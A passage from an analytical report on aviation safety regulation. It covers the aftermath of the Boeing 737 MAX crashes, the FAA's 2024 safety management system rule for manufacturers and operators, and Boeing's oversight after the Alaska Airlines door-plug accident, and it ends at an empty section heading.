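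Teal had the authority to approve the design but did not manage the people who understood it. The committee concluded that this reporting structure contributed to a general lack of accountability. The other manager, Keith Leverkuhn, ran the 737 MAX programme, and his team kept a countdown clock for major milestones in its conference room. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

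Prosecutors charged only one employee, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. A federal grand jury indicted him for fraud in 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's board had removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. Muilenburg later paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle civil charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission that he had misled investors after the crashes.

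### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS, but agreed the same day to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility, accepted fines of almost $250 million and agreed to pay $500 million into a fund for the victims' relatives, as The Texas Tribune (2023) reported. Boeing also promised to improve its compliance programme.

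The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that in May 2024 the department declared Boeing in breach of the agreement for failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. In effect, prosecutors had tried their own form of management-based regulation and concluded after more than three years that it had not worked. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government planned to select an independent monitor.

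In May 2025, the department decided not to prosecute after all. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. But he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

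Some of the families appealed. In March 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges ruled that the government had not violated the families' rights as crime victims, and that the court had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). By September, a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates was about to start making payments (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The government can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the latest agreement.

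No court has therefore convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the crashes. Having an accountable executive might not have changed this, because the charge was fraud and prosecutors would still have had to prove that the executive knew about the deception.

### The Act of December 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Section 102 required the FAA to make companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate have an SMS. The JATR had recommended only that the FAA encourage manufacturers to create an independent safety function, and had mentioned an SMS as one way to do it.

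Under section 102, the systems had to follow ICAO's Annex 19, which brought in the accountable executive without naming the role. Congress also added requirements that reflect what had gone wrong at Boeing:

- Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards and concerns without fear of reprisal, and the company must send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year.
- A code of ethics, covering officers as well as other staff, must make clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority.
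- Manufacturers must collect feedback from airlines and pilots, to check that the assumptions behind a design remain valid.

The FAA carried out section 102 in its 2024 rule. The reporting summaries are probably the most useful addition, because they give the regulator internal company information that managers might prefer to withhold. The code of ethics is much harder to enforce, and having one in 2011 would not necessarily have stopped Boeing from signing the Southwest contract.

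Other sections of the Act deal with disclosure and delegation more directly. Section 105 requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a crew command, including how it works and how it can fail. They must also report later changes, and pilot manuals must describe these systems. The FAA can fine companies that knowingly withhold this information.

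Section 106 bars the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Section 107 requires the FAA to approve the members of a manufacturer's certification unit and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. Section 113 requires a rule under which manufacturers must update a safety assessment after each significant design change, using realistic reaction times for pilots.

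### What an SMS and an accountable executive might have changed

An SMS would have had the best chance of catching the missing assessment. The stronger MCAS was clearly a revised system, so it would have triggered safety risk management under Part 5. An auditor with no knowledge of aerodynamics could have compared the dates of the redesign and the last analysis. Boeing might have responded with a short memo saying that high speed was still the critical case, but someone would have had to sign it, and someone else could have challenged it.

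The test pilot's result should also have come to light. Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, while its safety analysis continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. The company had the evidence and needed only a process, such as safety assurance, that required someone to reconcile the two numbers.

An SMS is less certain to have removed the reliance on one sensor. A member of Boeing's certification unit had already identified the hazard in 2015, asking whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineers accepted it because they expected pilots to cope, and the same expectation would have produced the same rating in a risk matrix. A technical rule against letting one sensor control such a function would have been more reliable.

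Confidential reporting would have helped only if someone outside the design team had handled the reports. In June 2016, another unit member raised concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings after a test flight, and colleagues, mainly test pilots, dismissed them. The JATR could not identify an independent group at Boeing that coordinated safety analysis, because each team assessed its own designs. Such a group could have taken up the concern, but Part 5 does not require companies to have an independent group with power over designs. It leaves the managers responsible for the process to decide whether to accept a risk, and at Boeing those managers were also responsible for the schedule.

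An SMS could have done little to prevent the failures of disclosure. A company can analyse a hazard thoroughly and still keep the analysis from its regulator, and an SMS is a poor defence against employees who mean to mislead. Sections 105 and 106 address this problem, as does adequate staffing at the FAA.

An accountable executive would probably not have noticed the technical flaw either. Teal was much closer to the design than a chief executive would have been, and having to sign for it did not lead him to ask how many sensors MCAS used. The executive would, however, have controlled both money and schedule, and could have paid for the backup airspeed indicator that managers rejected over cost concerns in 2013, or slowed the line when a factory supervisor warned in 2018 that production pressure was harming quality. But the same person would have answered to shareholders for the Southwest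 discount, and the FAA's definition does not remove that conflict.

This conflict was sharpest after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing continued working on new software. An SMS would have required Boeing to reassess the risk after the accident, but Boeing and the FAA did this anyway and temporarily accepted the risk. As chief executive, Muilenburg already had the power to recommend a grounding, but Boeing recommended one only after the second crash.

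## The 2024 rule for aircraft manufacturers

Congress wanted aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS by December 2024. The FAA proposed a rule in January 2023, received 186 comments and published the final version on 26 April 2024. The rule gave existing manufacturers until 28 May 2027, almost two and a half years after the date Congress wanted. An advisory committee of industry representatives had recommended such a rule in October 2014, before the 737 MAX crashes.

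The new rule extended Part 5, which had previously applied only to airlines. Manufacturers must now build a safety management system with the same four components and name an accountable executive under the same definition. At a company that holds both a type certificate and a production certificate, the executive must have final authority over design and production and control the money and staff for both. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the stronger MCAS but didn't manage the engineers who worked on it, would not have qualified. Part 5 doesn't require the FAA to approve the company's choice.

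### Which companies the rule covers

The rule applies to companies that both design and build the same aircraft, engine or propeller. It also covers companies that build another company's design under licence, and companies that license their designs for others to build. Congress had required an SMS only for companies holding both design and production certificates, and the FAA added the licensing cases. Without them, two companies that split design and production between them could both have fallen outside the rule.

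The FAA expected about 65 manufacturers to need an SMS. They range from makers of large airliners to very small firms, and one commenter doubted that the rule would much benefit builders of hot air balloons.

The rule exempts companies that make only parts, repair stations, and holders of supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design. The FAA considered covering about 3,000 more design and production companies, which would have cost roughly $32 million more a year, but said it lacked the data to show a safety benefit. It could not quantify the benefits of covering the companies it did include either, so it held the wider option to a stricter test. Parts makers and holders of supplemental certificates can still join a voluntary programme, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024).

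Foreign designers are mostly exempt too. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer pointed out that the draft would have covered a foreign company that licensed its design to an American factory, even though the company's own regulator was responsible for the design. The FAA agreed and excluded foreign companies that hold only validated certificates, which it issues for designs that another authority has approved. A foreign company that obtains an American production certificate for its own design must still comply.

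Most of the companies the rule affects don't build aircraft. It covers 1,848 charter and commuter operators and 715 air tour companies. Congress had not asked the agency to include them, and the agency acknowledged in its press release that the rule goes beyond the 2020 Act (FAA, 2024). About 275 of the charter and commuter operators have one employee. A company whose only pilot does all the work doesn't need a confidential reporting system, because nobody else is there to submit or receive reports.

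### What manufacturers must do, and by when

A manufacturer starts by writing an organisational description, which summarises its aviation processes, the purpose of its products, the environment they operate in, and the people, equipment and facilities it needs. The FAA had proposed that every company under Part 5 write one and include a list of all the outside organisations that contribute to safety. It dropped the list, which could have run to thousands of names at a large company. It also exempted airlines and charter operators from writing the description because they already document most of the information elsewhere.

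The agency kept the description for manufacturers because they might otherwise have assumed that their SMS had to cover only the factory, since a production certificate comes with rules on how the company is organised and a type certificate doesn't. The description must include design and certification, the part of Boeing's work where the MCAS failures arose. An SMS confined to the assembly line would not have covered them.

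The next step is an implementation plan, which explains how the company will use new or existing procedures to meet each requirement. Existing manufacturers had to submit their plans by 28 November 2024, six months after the rule took effect, and the FAA must approve each one. The FAA estimated that the average company would need 32 hours to write the plan and eight to write the description. Many of these companies are small, but the estimates are still low enough to suggest that the agency didn't expect much detail.

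The manufacturer then has until 28 May 2027 to put the system into operation. The FAA had proposed December 2025, but companies such as the engine maker Pratt & Whitney objected that this was too soon. The requirements for charter and air tour operators differ mainly in what the FAA examines:

| Company | SMS must be working by | What the FAA does |
|---|---|---|
| Existing manufacturer | 28 May 2027 | Approves the implementation plan, then verifies and evaluates the SMS |
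| New manufacturer | 36 months after it submits its plan | Requires the plan before issuing a production certificate |
| Existing charter or air tour operator | 28 May 2027 | Receives a declaration and checks the SMS during routine surveillance |
| New charter or air tour operator | Start of operations | Assesses the SMS during the application |

Existing manufacturers face closer scrutiny than existing charter operators because the FAA sees their plans before the systems are running. If a plan left out the design office, for example, the agency could object years before the deadline. But Part 5 does not require the FAA, after approving a plan, to accept the finished SMS before the manufacturer relies on it.

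The treatment of new manufacturers is harder to defend. A new charter company must have a working SMS before it carries its first paying passenger, while a new manufacturer can hold a production certificate for up to three years without one. The duty to have an SMS begins only when a company that has, or has licensed, a type certificate applies to produce the aircraft. By then, the company that designed it has made most of the important design decisions. A start-up could therefore repeat Boeing's mistake of strengthening a system without reassessing it, and still comply with Part 5. It would still have to satisfy the technical rules for certifying a design, which Congress tightened in 2020.

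The deadlines for existing companies have not changed so far. The FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026), dated 17 June 2026, still lists 28 May 2027 as the deadline for charter and air tour operators, and it applies the same date to some charter applicants who were on the agency's waiting list before 21 January 2025. There is no known change to the manufacturers' dates.

Many operators may struggle to meet the deadline. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reported that more than a quarter of respondents to an industry survey of helicopter and other vertical-flight operators said they were unprepared or only starting. In August 2026, Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* noted that most charter operators had not yet said they would comply.

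In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, pilot and quality auditor Raul Bonadia Rodrigues worries about operators that will comply only on paper. He says most charter operators have one or two aircraft and rarely employ a safety analyst or a full-time auditor. They may be tempted to produce the documents, meet the deadline and move on. Because existing operators only have to declare that they comply, the FAA might take some time to notice.

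### Passing hazards to other companies

The FAA uses a hypothetical example to explain why the rule should cover manufacturers. A technician on an aircraft production line unknowingly completes an assembly with a wrongly calibrated tool. Later, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the manufacturer.

The manufacturer applies safety risk management and traces the problems to the tool. It corrects the calibration process and inspects its tools more often. It also works out which delivered aircraft may have the fault, and sends maintenance instructions to every operator. According to the FAA, without an SMS the hazard might go unrecognised and remain on each of those aircraft.

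In this example, the pilots must report the hazard, the airline must tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must investigate. The 2015 rule already covered the pilots' reports, and the new section 5.57 covers the airline's message to the manufacturer. It requires a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of the company's knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. Interfacing persons are people and organisations that contribute to the safety of the company's products or services, such as suppliers, airports and repair stations, but normally not passengers or competitors.

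Another new provision requires companies with an SMS to investigate the notices they receive. The FAA's first draft required only a procedure for receiving them, so a company could have complied by filing each notice without investigating it.

A second example from the FAA shows a weakness. An air ambulance company finds that its helicopter's terrain alarm is sometimes too quiet to hear. It rules out damaged wiring and calls the helicopter's manufacturer, which explains that a previous owner added the alarm under a supplemental type certificate. The company then finds the alarm's manufacturer and sends it a notice.

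But the alarm's manufacturer holds only a supplemental certificate, so Part 5 doesn't require it to have an SMS or to investigate. Other regulations on reporting defects may apply. The air ambulance company also doesn't have to warn other operators with the same alarm, because those operators don't contribute to the safety of its services. They may learn of the problem only if the manufacturer acts.

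Several companies disliked the duty to share. GE Aerospace said that the person who finds a hazard may not know who can fix it. The FAA addressed this by requiring companies to share only to the best of their knowledge. A cargo airline association feared that employees would report less. Others raised the more serious objection that they might face lawsuits or lose trade secrets. The law that protects voluntary reports from freedom-of-information requests does not cover hazard reports that companies must send to the FAA under section 5.57, although the agency would remove trade secrets before releasing anything. The FAA cannot stop a private recipient from publishing a notice, so it suggested that companies sign non-disclosure agreements.

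The FAA's paperwork estimate assumes that each company, whether a large airline or a balloon maker, will send one notice a year. This seems far too low for a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers.

### What counts as a hazard

The FAA proposed three changes to its 2015 definition of a hazard to match ICAO's. The definition would cover objects as well as conditions, cover incidents as well as accidents, and use "with the potential to cause" instead of "could foreseeably cause". The FAA adopted the first two changes but kept "could foreseeably cause".

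Pratt & Whitney and others argued that including incidents would divert effort to less serious matters. The FAA replied that the same conditions cause incidents and accidents. Whatever leads two aircraft to pass dangerously close could also make them collide, so a company that looks for the causes of accidents should already be finding the causes of incidents.

Commenters feared that the third change would set no limit on what a company had to consider. Almost any object has the potential to contribute to an accident in some circumstances, so an inspector could always ask why the company had not considered one more. The FAA agreed that the phrase was too open-ended and kept "foreseeably", even though one of its main reasons for the rule was to align more closely with ICAO.

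The narrower definition lets a company argue after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the hazard, and the argument may be more convincing if the company never looked very hard. Whether it succeeds depends largely on whether inspectors ask what a competent company would have foreseen, or only what this one did. The argument would not have helped Boeing, where an employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

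### Employee reports and the code of ethics

The new rule adds that employees must be able to use the confidential reporting system "without concern of reprisal for reporting". Companies may still discipline deliberate misconduct. They may also accept anonymous reports, though the FAA warned that they can't ask an anonymous employee follow-up questions.

Only companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate must submit the twice-yearly summaries of these reports that Congress ordered. The FAA did not extend the duty to others because the law protects only these manufacturers' summaries from public disclosure. Manufacturers' trade associations said that preparing the summaries could cost almost $100,000 a year. The FAA estimated only eight hours of work a year for each company, reasoning that a manufacturer with an SMS would already be collecting and reviewing the reports.

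MARPA, an association of parts makers, asked what the FAA would do with the summaries. The agency said only that Congress had directed it to require them. An inspector could use a summary to decide what to examine on the next visit, but the rule doesn't require this.

The requirement that the code of ethics call safety the organisation's highest priority caused a more fundamental dispute. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) argued that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. The aircraft maker Piper preferred to call safety a "core value". Two manufacturers' associations wanted the code to give the highest priority to compliance with safety standards, which would have added no new obligation for their members.

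The FAA kept Congress's wording and extended the requirement to airlines, charter companies and air tour operators. It said that safety "must not be compromised" when it conflicts with other considerations. But it also said that a company should reduce risk to an acceptable level, that no one can eliminate risk from aviation, and that the code creates no new standard of performance. In practice, a manufacturer can weigh safety against cost once a risk is acceptable, and under Part 5 it decides which risks are acceptable.

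### The costs and the evidence

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year over five years. It also looked through accidents from 2015 to 2019 for those whose risk an SMS could have reduced:

| Group | Companies | Annualised cost | Accidents that an SMS could have mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | About 65 | $4.9 million | 11 |
| Charter and commuter operators | 1,848 | $35.3 million | 35 |
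| Air tour operators | 715 | $7.1 million | 4 |
| Airlines revising an existing SMS | 66 | $0.05 million | Not estimated |

Manufacturers account for about a tenth of the cost but more than a fifth of the accidents, so their part of the rule looks like the best value. A single design fault can affect every aircraft of a type, including those abroad, and the FAA noted that people in other countries would benefit too. For a manufacturer with 10,000 employees, the FAA's method gives a one-off cost of about $2.8 million and $1.1 million a year after that. If the MAX had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest a contract penalty of at least 70 times that one-off cost.

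These estimates come from a small sample of companies in the FAA's voluntary programme, and they exclude the cost of fixing the hazards found through an SMS. One charter company, Phoenix Air Group, said its fixes had cost anywhere from nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars for each aircraft modified. A manufacturer may have to redesign a system that is already on hundreds of aircraft, which could easily cost more than the whole SMS.

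The FAA put no monetary value on the benefits, although it had given a range in 2015. It could not say how likely an SMS was to prevent any of the 50 accidents. When commenters asked for studies, it acknowledged a "lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS" and argued instead that finding hazards allows companies to deal with them. The argument is sensible, but the agency had already used it in 2015, and by 2024 every American airline had had an SMS for at least six years.

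To update its figures, the FAA later listed ten accidents from 2020 and 2021 that an SMS could potentially have prevented, including a helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, that killed nine people. But the helicopter's operator had already voluntarily adopted the kind of system that the FAA was proposing to require. The NTSB had found that the operator's failure to use and oversee its SMS properly contributed to the crash.

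Manufacturers also had little experience with safety management systems. Thirty design and production companies had joined the voluntary programme by 31 October 2023, but the FAA had accepted the systems of only five. Participants told the agency that executives now heard about new safety issues sooner, and one said that formal action followed within hours for high risks and within 90 days for low ones. Faster decisions are a plausible benefit, but companies that volunteer are probably more enthusiastic about the systems than the rest.

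### Other objections

MARPA argued that the rule duplicated existing requirements for manufacturers. The FAA answered that the older rules cover the product, while Part 5 covers how the company works. An engine maker must already show that dangerous failures of a particular engine are unlikely enough. If the company adopts a new process for designing engines, Part 5 also requires it to ask whether that process could introduce a safety problem. The distinction is useful, but the calibrated tool is an awkward example of it, because a manufacturer's existing quality system should also catch a faulty tool.

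Although the FAA excluded parts makers from the rule, a trade association predicted that manufacturers would write SMS duties into their supply contracts, leaving a supplier with several customers to follow several different systems. The FAA dismissed the concern, saying that manufacturers already manage the quality of the parts they buy. GE Aerospace is now helping suppliers, including the components maker Woodward, to build an SMS, according to AirPro News' *GE Aerospace Helps Suppliers Adopt Safety Management Systems* (2026), which is some sign that the association was right to expect SMS to spread to suppliers. This may partly make up for the exclusion, but a customer rather than the regulator will decide how good those systems have to be.

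A coalition of drone companies asked why one person had to hold all the accountable executive's powers, when a finance chief and a head of personnel might each do part of the job better. The FAA left the definition unchanged. Splitting the role would have defeated its purpose. The agency also ruled out delegating the role to a contractor, although outside consultants may build and run much of the rest of an SMS.

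The FAA gave its weakest answer to the objection about its own capacity. NBAA (2024) had asked that the agency have enough resources to oversee thousands of new systems, and other commenters complained of staff shortages and inspectors who interpreted the same guidance differently. The FAA said it was training its workforce and had updated its guidance, but it promised no extra inspectors. Canada ran into trouble when it introduced SMSs without enough people to oversee them, and the American rule covers far more small companies than Canada's did at first.

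### The European requirement

The EU's SMS requirement for design and production organisations took effect on 7 March 2023. EASA told the FAA that companies had until 7 March 2025 to implement it fully, more than two years before the American deadline. Japan and New Zealand also had requirements for manufacturers by the time the FAA finished its rule. EASA warned the FAA that giving manufacturers more time could delay American compliance with ICAO's standards, but the FAA did so.

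European rules also cover maintenance organisations, which have had to work towards an SMS since December 2022. The NTSB, EASA and Airbus urged the FAA to include American repair stations in its rule, but two trade associations called the idea redundant and expensive. The FAA left repair stations in its voluntary programme while it gathers more data on costs and benefits.

Some manufacturers need approvals in both the US and Europe. The FAA rejected the suggestion that they would need two separate systems, because Part 5 contains every element of ICAO's framework. NBAA objected that the code of ethics, the sharing of hazard information and the system description all went beyond that framework. ICAO's latest amendment has since added a system description, which includes links with other organisations. The FAA had removed those links from its own version to save companies the paperwork.

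## Boeing's safety management under supervision, 2019 to 2026

Boeing had a voluntary SMS before the 2024 rule required one, and the FAA accepted it in December 2020. Three years later, a door-sized piece of fuselage blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. An expert panel and the NTSB have both examined how the SMS worked inside the company, which makes Boeing the clearest test so far of an SMS at a manufacturer.

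### The voluntary system

When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 for their views on SMSs, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected only small benefits for its own safety and compliance. It hoped that companies would adopt SMSs voluntarily and make a rule unnecessary. The reply appears in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the report of an expert panel that the 2020 Act required.

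Boeing's SMS was voluntary only in that no regulation required it. In December 2015, the company agreed to implement one and pay $12 million as part of a settlement covering 13 FAA investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. Boeing then finished the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, before the FAA accepted the SMS five years after the settlement.

The crashes led Boeing to reorganise in 2019. Its board created a permanent safety committee and a product safety organisation. It also gave all the company's engineers their own chain of command, under the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Boeing opened a confidential reporting system called Speak Up that year.

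In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, whose office ran the safety management system and housed the unit that made certification decisions for the FAA. This officer reported to the chief engineer, so the post resembled an airline's director of safety more than an accountable executive.

The SMS began operating in June 2021, but Boeing did not expect to integrate it fully into the production line until 2025. The FAA had accepted it because Boeing had the necessary processes and procedures and had shown how it carried them out. After that, the FAA did no surveillance of the system because it had no guidance for overseeing a programme that no regulation required.

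### What the expert panel found

The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, among them the manager of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, with people ranging from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

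The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 of the recommendations were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and the FAA agreed with all 53.

Boeing's SMS documents followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture, and many employees could not explain what the SMS was for. Boeing had written the documents mainly to satisfy regulators and kept changing them. The only explanation for one revision of the main SMS manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned from it.

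Employees also told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt Boeing's older safety processes, so the two ran side by side. Boeing had detailed procedures for applying the SMS to product decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. This was a serious gap, because business decisions include hiring and production rates.

Fear of retaliation weakened the reporting system. A manager who decided an employee's pay, promotion or discipline might also investigate that employee's safety report. Workers doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports into the SMS. Boeing had made it harder for supervisors to interfere with its certification unit, but supervisors could still influence the salaries and furlough rankings of its members.

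The panel also looked at executives' pay, where product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. In January 2023, the FAA proposed that every manufacturer state in its code of ethics that safety is the highest priority. In August 2023, Boeing changed its SMS policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation".

The panel judged a system less than three years old, and existing airlines had been given three years to build theirs. The panel relied mostly on qualitative methods and could not tell how much Boeing had improved since 2019. Boeing was partly responsible, because it gave the panel no measurements when asked whether its changes to the certification unit had worked.

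### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its report, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost its left door plug at about 14,800 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The plug fills an opening where some versions of the 737 have an emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure rapidly. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew returned safely to Portland.

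The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to two days at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The fuselage had arrived from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with the plug properly bolted. Boeing then found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and somebody opened it on 18 September 2023 to give Spirit's workers access. This meant removing the four bolts that stopped the plug from sliding upwards.

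Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and triggered an inspection. A senior manager had noted the day before that any removal "needs to [be] written first", but nobody wrote the record. The only member of the 24-person door team with real experience of opening plugs was on leave that day and the next.

On the evening of 19 September, somebody closed the plug without the bolts when no one from the door team was on duty. A photograph shared by employees showed three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The next day, an inspector checked only the paperwork before giving the final sign-off after the rivet repair. Boeing later found that, contrary to her training, she had not repeated the inspections listed in the work instructions. The paperwork included no removal record to prompt her to check the plug, and the wall panels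 already covered it. Over later flights, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

No one the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Airlines later inspected nearly all the other 737-9s and found the bolts in place, so this mistake was rare. But Boeing had known for years about the weakness that allowed it.

### The warnings Boeing already had

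The instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when a record was needed. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction featured in 16 compliance cases from 2018 to 2023. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA raised the other seven. One of Boeing's disclosures involved a wing panel that had come off in flight.

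Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, a few possibly after the accident. Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts on the subject from 2020 to 2023. One of these, a reminder to document removals, went out eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

In June 2023, Boeing began a formal risk assessment of parts removals under its SMS, partly because the data showed recurring problems. It had not finished the assessment when the accident happened seven months later. The NTSB concluded that the SMS "did not proactively identify the risk". That is true of the missing bolts, but Boeing had already identified the broader hazard and failed to act in time. The FAA's air traffic service similarly failed to act on controllers' warnings about helicopters near Washington.

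Before the accident, Boeing did not assess another hazard, its influx of inexperienced workers. Production of the 737 fell from about 52 a month before 2018 to fewer than ten at the low point of the pandemic, and many experienced workers left. When Boeing increased production again in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. Its senior vice president of quality knew of no risk assessment of this change. Four of the five door team members whom the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors.

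Boeing reviewed its readiness before raising production, but the review concentrated on whether it had enough parts and people to build the aircraft. A properly run SMS should have led Boeing to ask whether new workers could do unusual jobs safely when the one expert was away. Replacing much of an experienced workforce should arguably trigger safety risk management under Part 5, although a company could say that it had changed its staff and not its systems.

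The NTSB called Boeing's SMS "an immature program that lacked formal FAA oversight". None of the 15 production workers, inspectors and front-line managers the NTSB asked could explain what an SMS was. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work.

### What the FAA missed

The FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing's production, with five inspectors assigned to the 737. Most of the inspectors interviewed had received no training in safety management systems. In the year to September 2023, FAA audits at Renton recorded 68 alleged violations. None mentioned the instruction for removing parts, although the agency had dealt with cases involving it since 2018.

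The FAA's tools made such patterns hard to see. It normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. It planned audits with software that gave each factory a risk rating, but Boeing's three main sites would always have received the highest rating because of their output, number of models and use of suppliers. The rating therefore could not help inspectors decide where in a factory to look. The NTSB listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause of the accident.

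FAA checks on every finished aircraft did not prevent the accident either. According to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026), the agency suspended Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and began to return it only in 2025. The FAA, not Boeing, must therefore have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft, but by then the cabin wall hid the empty bolt holes.

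### Limits on production and certification

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection the day after the accident. Later that month, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It also added inspectors at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Kansas, and audited the 737 line. The audit found violations in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes, stored parts and checked its products.

The FAA ordered Boeing to produce a comprehensive plan for improving quality and safety. The expert panel had recommended giving Boeing six months to respond to its findings, but the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Senior FAA officials then met with Boeing every week to review its progress.

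Boeing and the FAA refined six indicators of the factory's health, including the share of proficient employees, the hours spent on rework, and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory. Boeing had previously tracked these mainly to manage production, but it now set criteria for when each one would trigger action under the SMS.

Boeing also adopted a "move ready" rule. An aircraft with important work unfinished may advance to the next position on the line only after Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to control it. New door team members must watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Only people with extra training may open a removal record.

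The limits loosened in stages. The table combines actual output with the FAA's limits:

| Period | 737s a month | Who certified each new 737 MAX as airworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crashes | About 52 built | Boeing |
| Before the door-plug accident | About 30 to 38 built | FAA |
| From January 2024 | Limit of 38 | FAA |
| From autumn 2025 | Limit of 42 | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks |
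| Summer 2026 | Boeing working up to 47 | Boeing, from 20 July |

The first limit blocked Boeing's planned return to earlier production rates, though it did not force Boeing to cut production. The difference between 38 and 47 aircraft a month is 108 a year. By comparison, the fines the FAA proposed in September 2025 totaled $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one airliner. The alleged violations included pressuring a member of Boeing's certification unit to approve an aircraft so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing had far more to gain from persuading the FAA to raise the limit than from avoiding such a fine.

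In the same month, the FAA began to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some of its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026), which let the FAA compare the two sets of results. Over eight months, it saw "comparable production quality findings". On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could certify all aircraft of both types from the following week. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) called the decision a significant milestone for the company.

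The comparison was a sensible way to check whether Boeing's staff were more lenient than the government's, but it was less useful for finding defects that neither group could see at the end of the production line. The FAA said its inspectors would now spend more of their time looking for risks earlier in production, when someone might have noticed that a door plug had been opened without paperwork.

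### Audits of the regulator

The transport department's inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, had begun examining the FAA's oversight of Boeing in July 2022. The results, published in October 2024, agreed with much of what the NTSB had found. The inspector general found that the FAA could not plan its audits effectively or reliably identify recurring problems, and recommended that it regularly evaluate Boeing's SMS, including how the SMS worked with the company's older quality system. The FAA set itself deadlines from September 2025 to March 2028 for making improvements.

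In November 2026, before the last of those deadlines, the inspector general announced another audit. The German aviation news site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026) that the audit will cover other manufacturers as well as Boeing. The auditors will examine the FAA's recently revised method of rating manufacturers' risks and how the agency checks manufacturers' systems for monitoring their suppliers. The FAA has returned certification powers to Boeing before anyone outside the agency has established whether its new way of choosing what to inspect works better than the old one.

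### Did the SMS change Boeing's behaviour?

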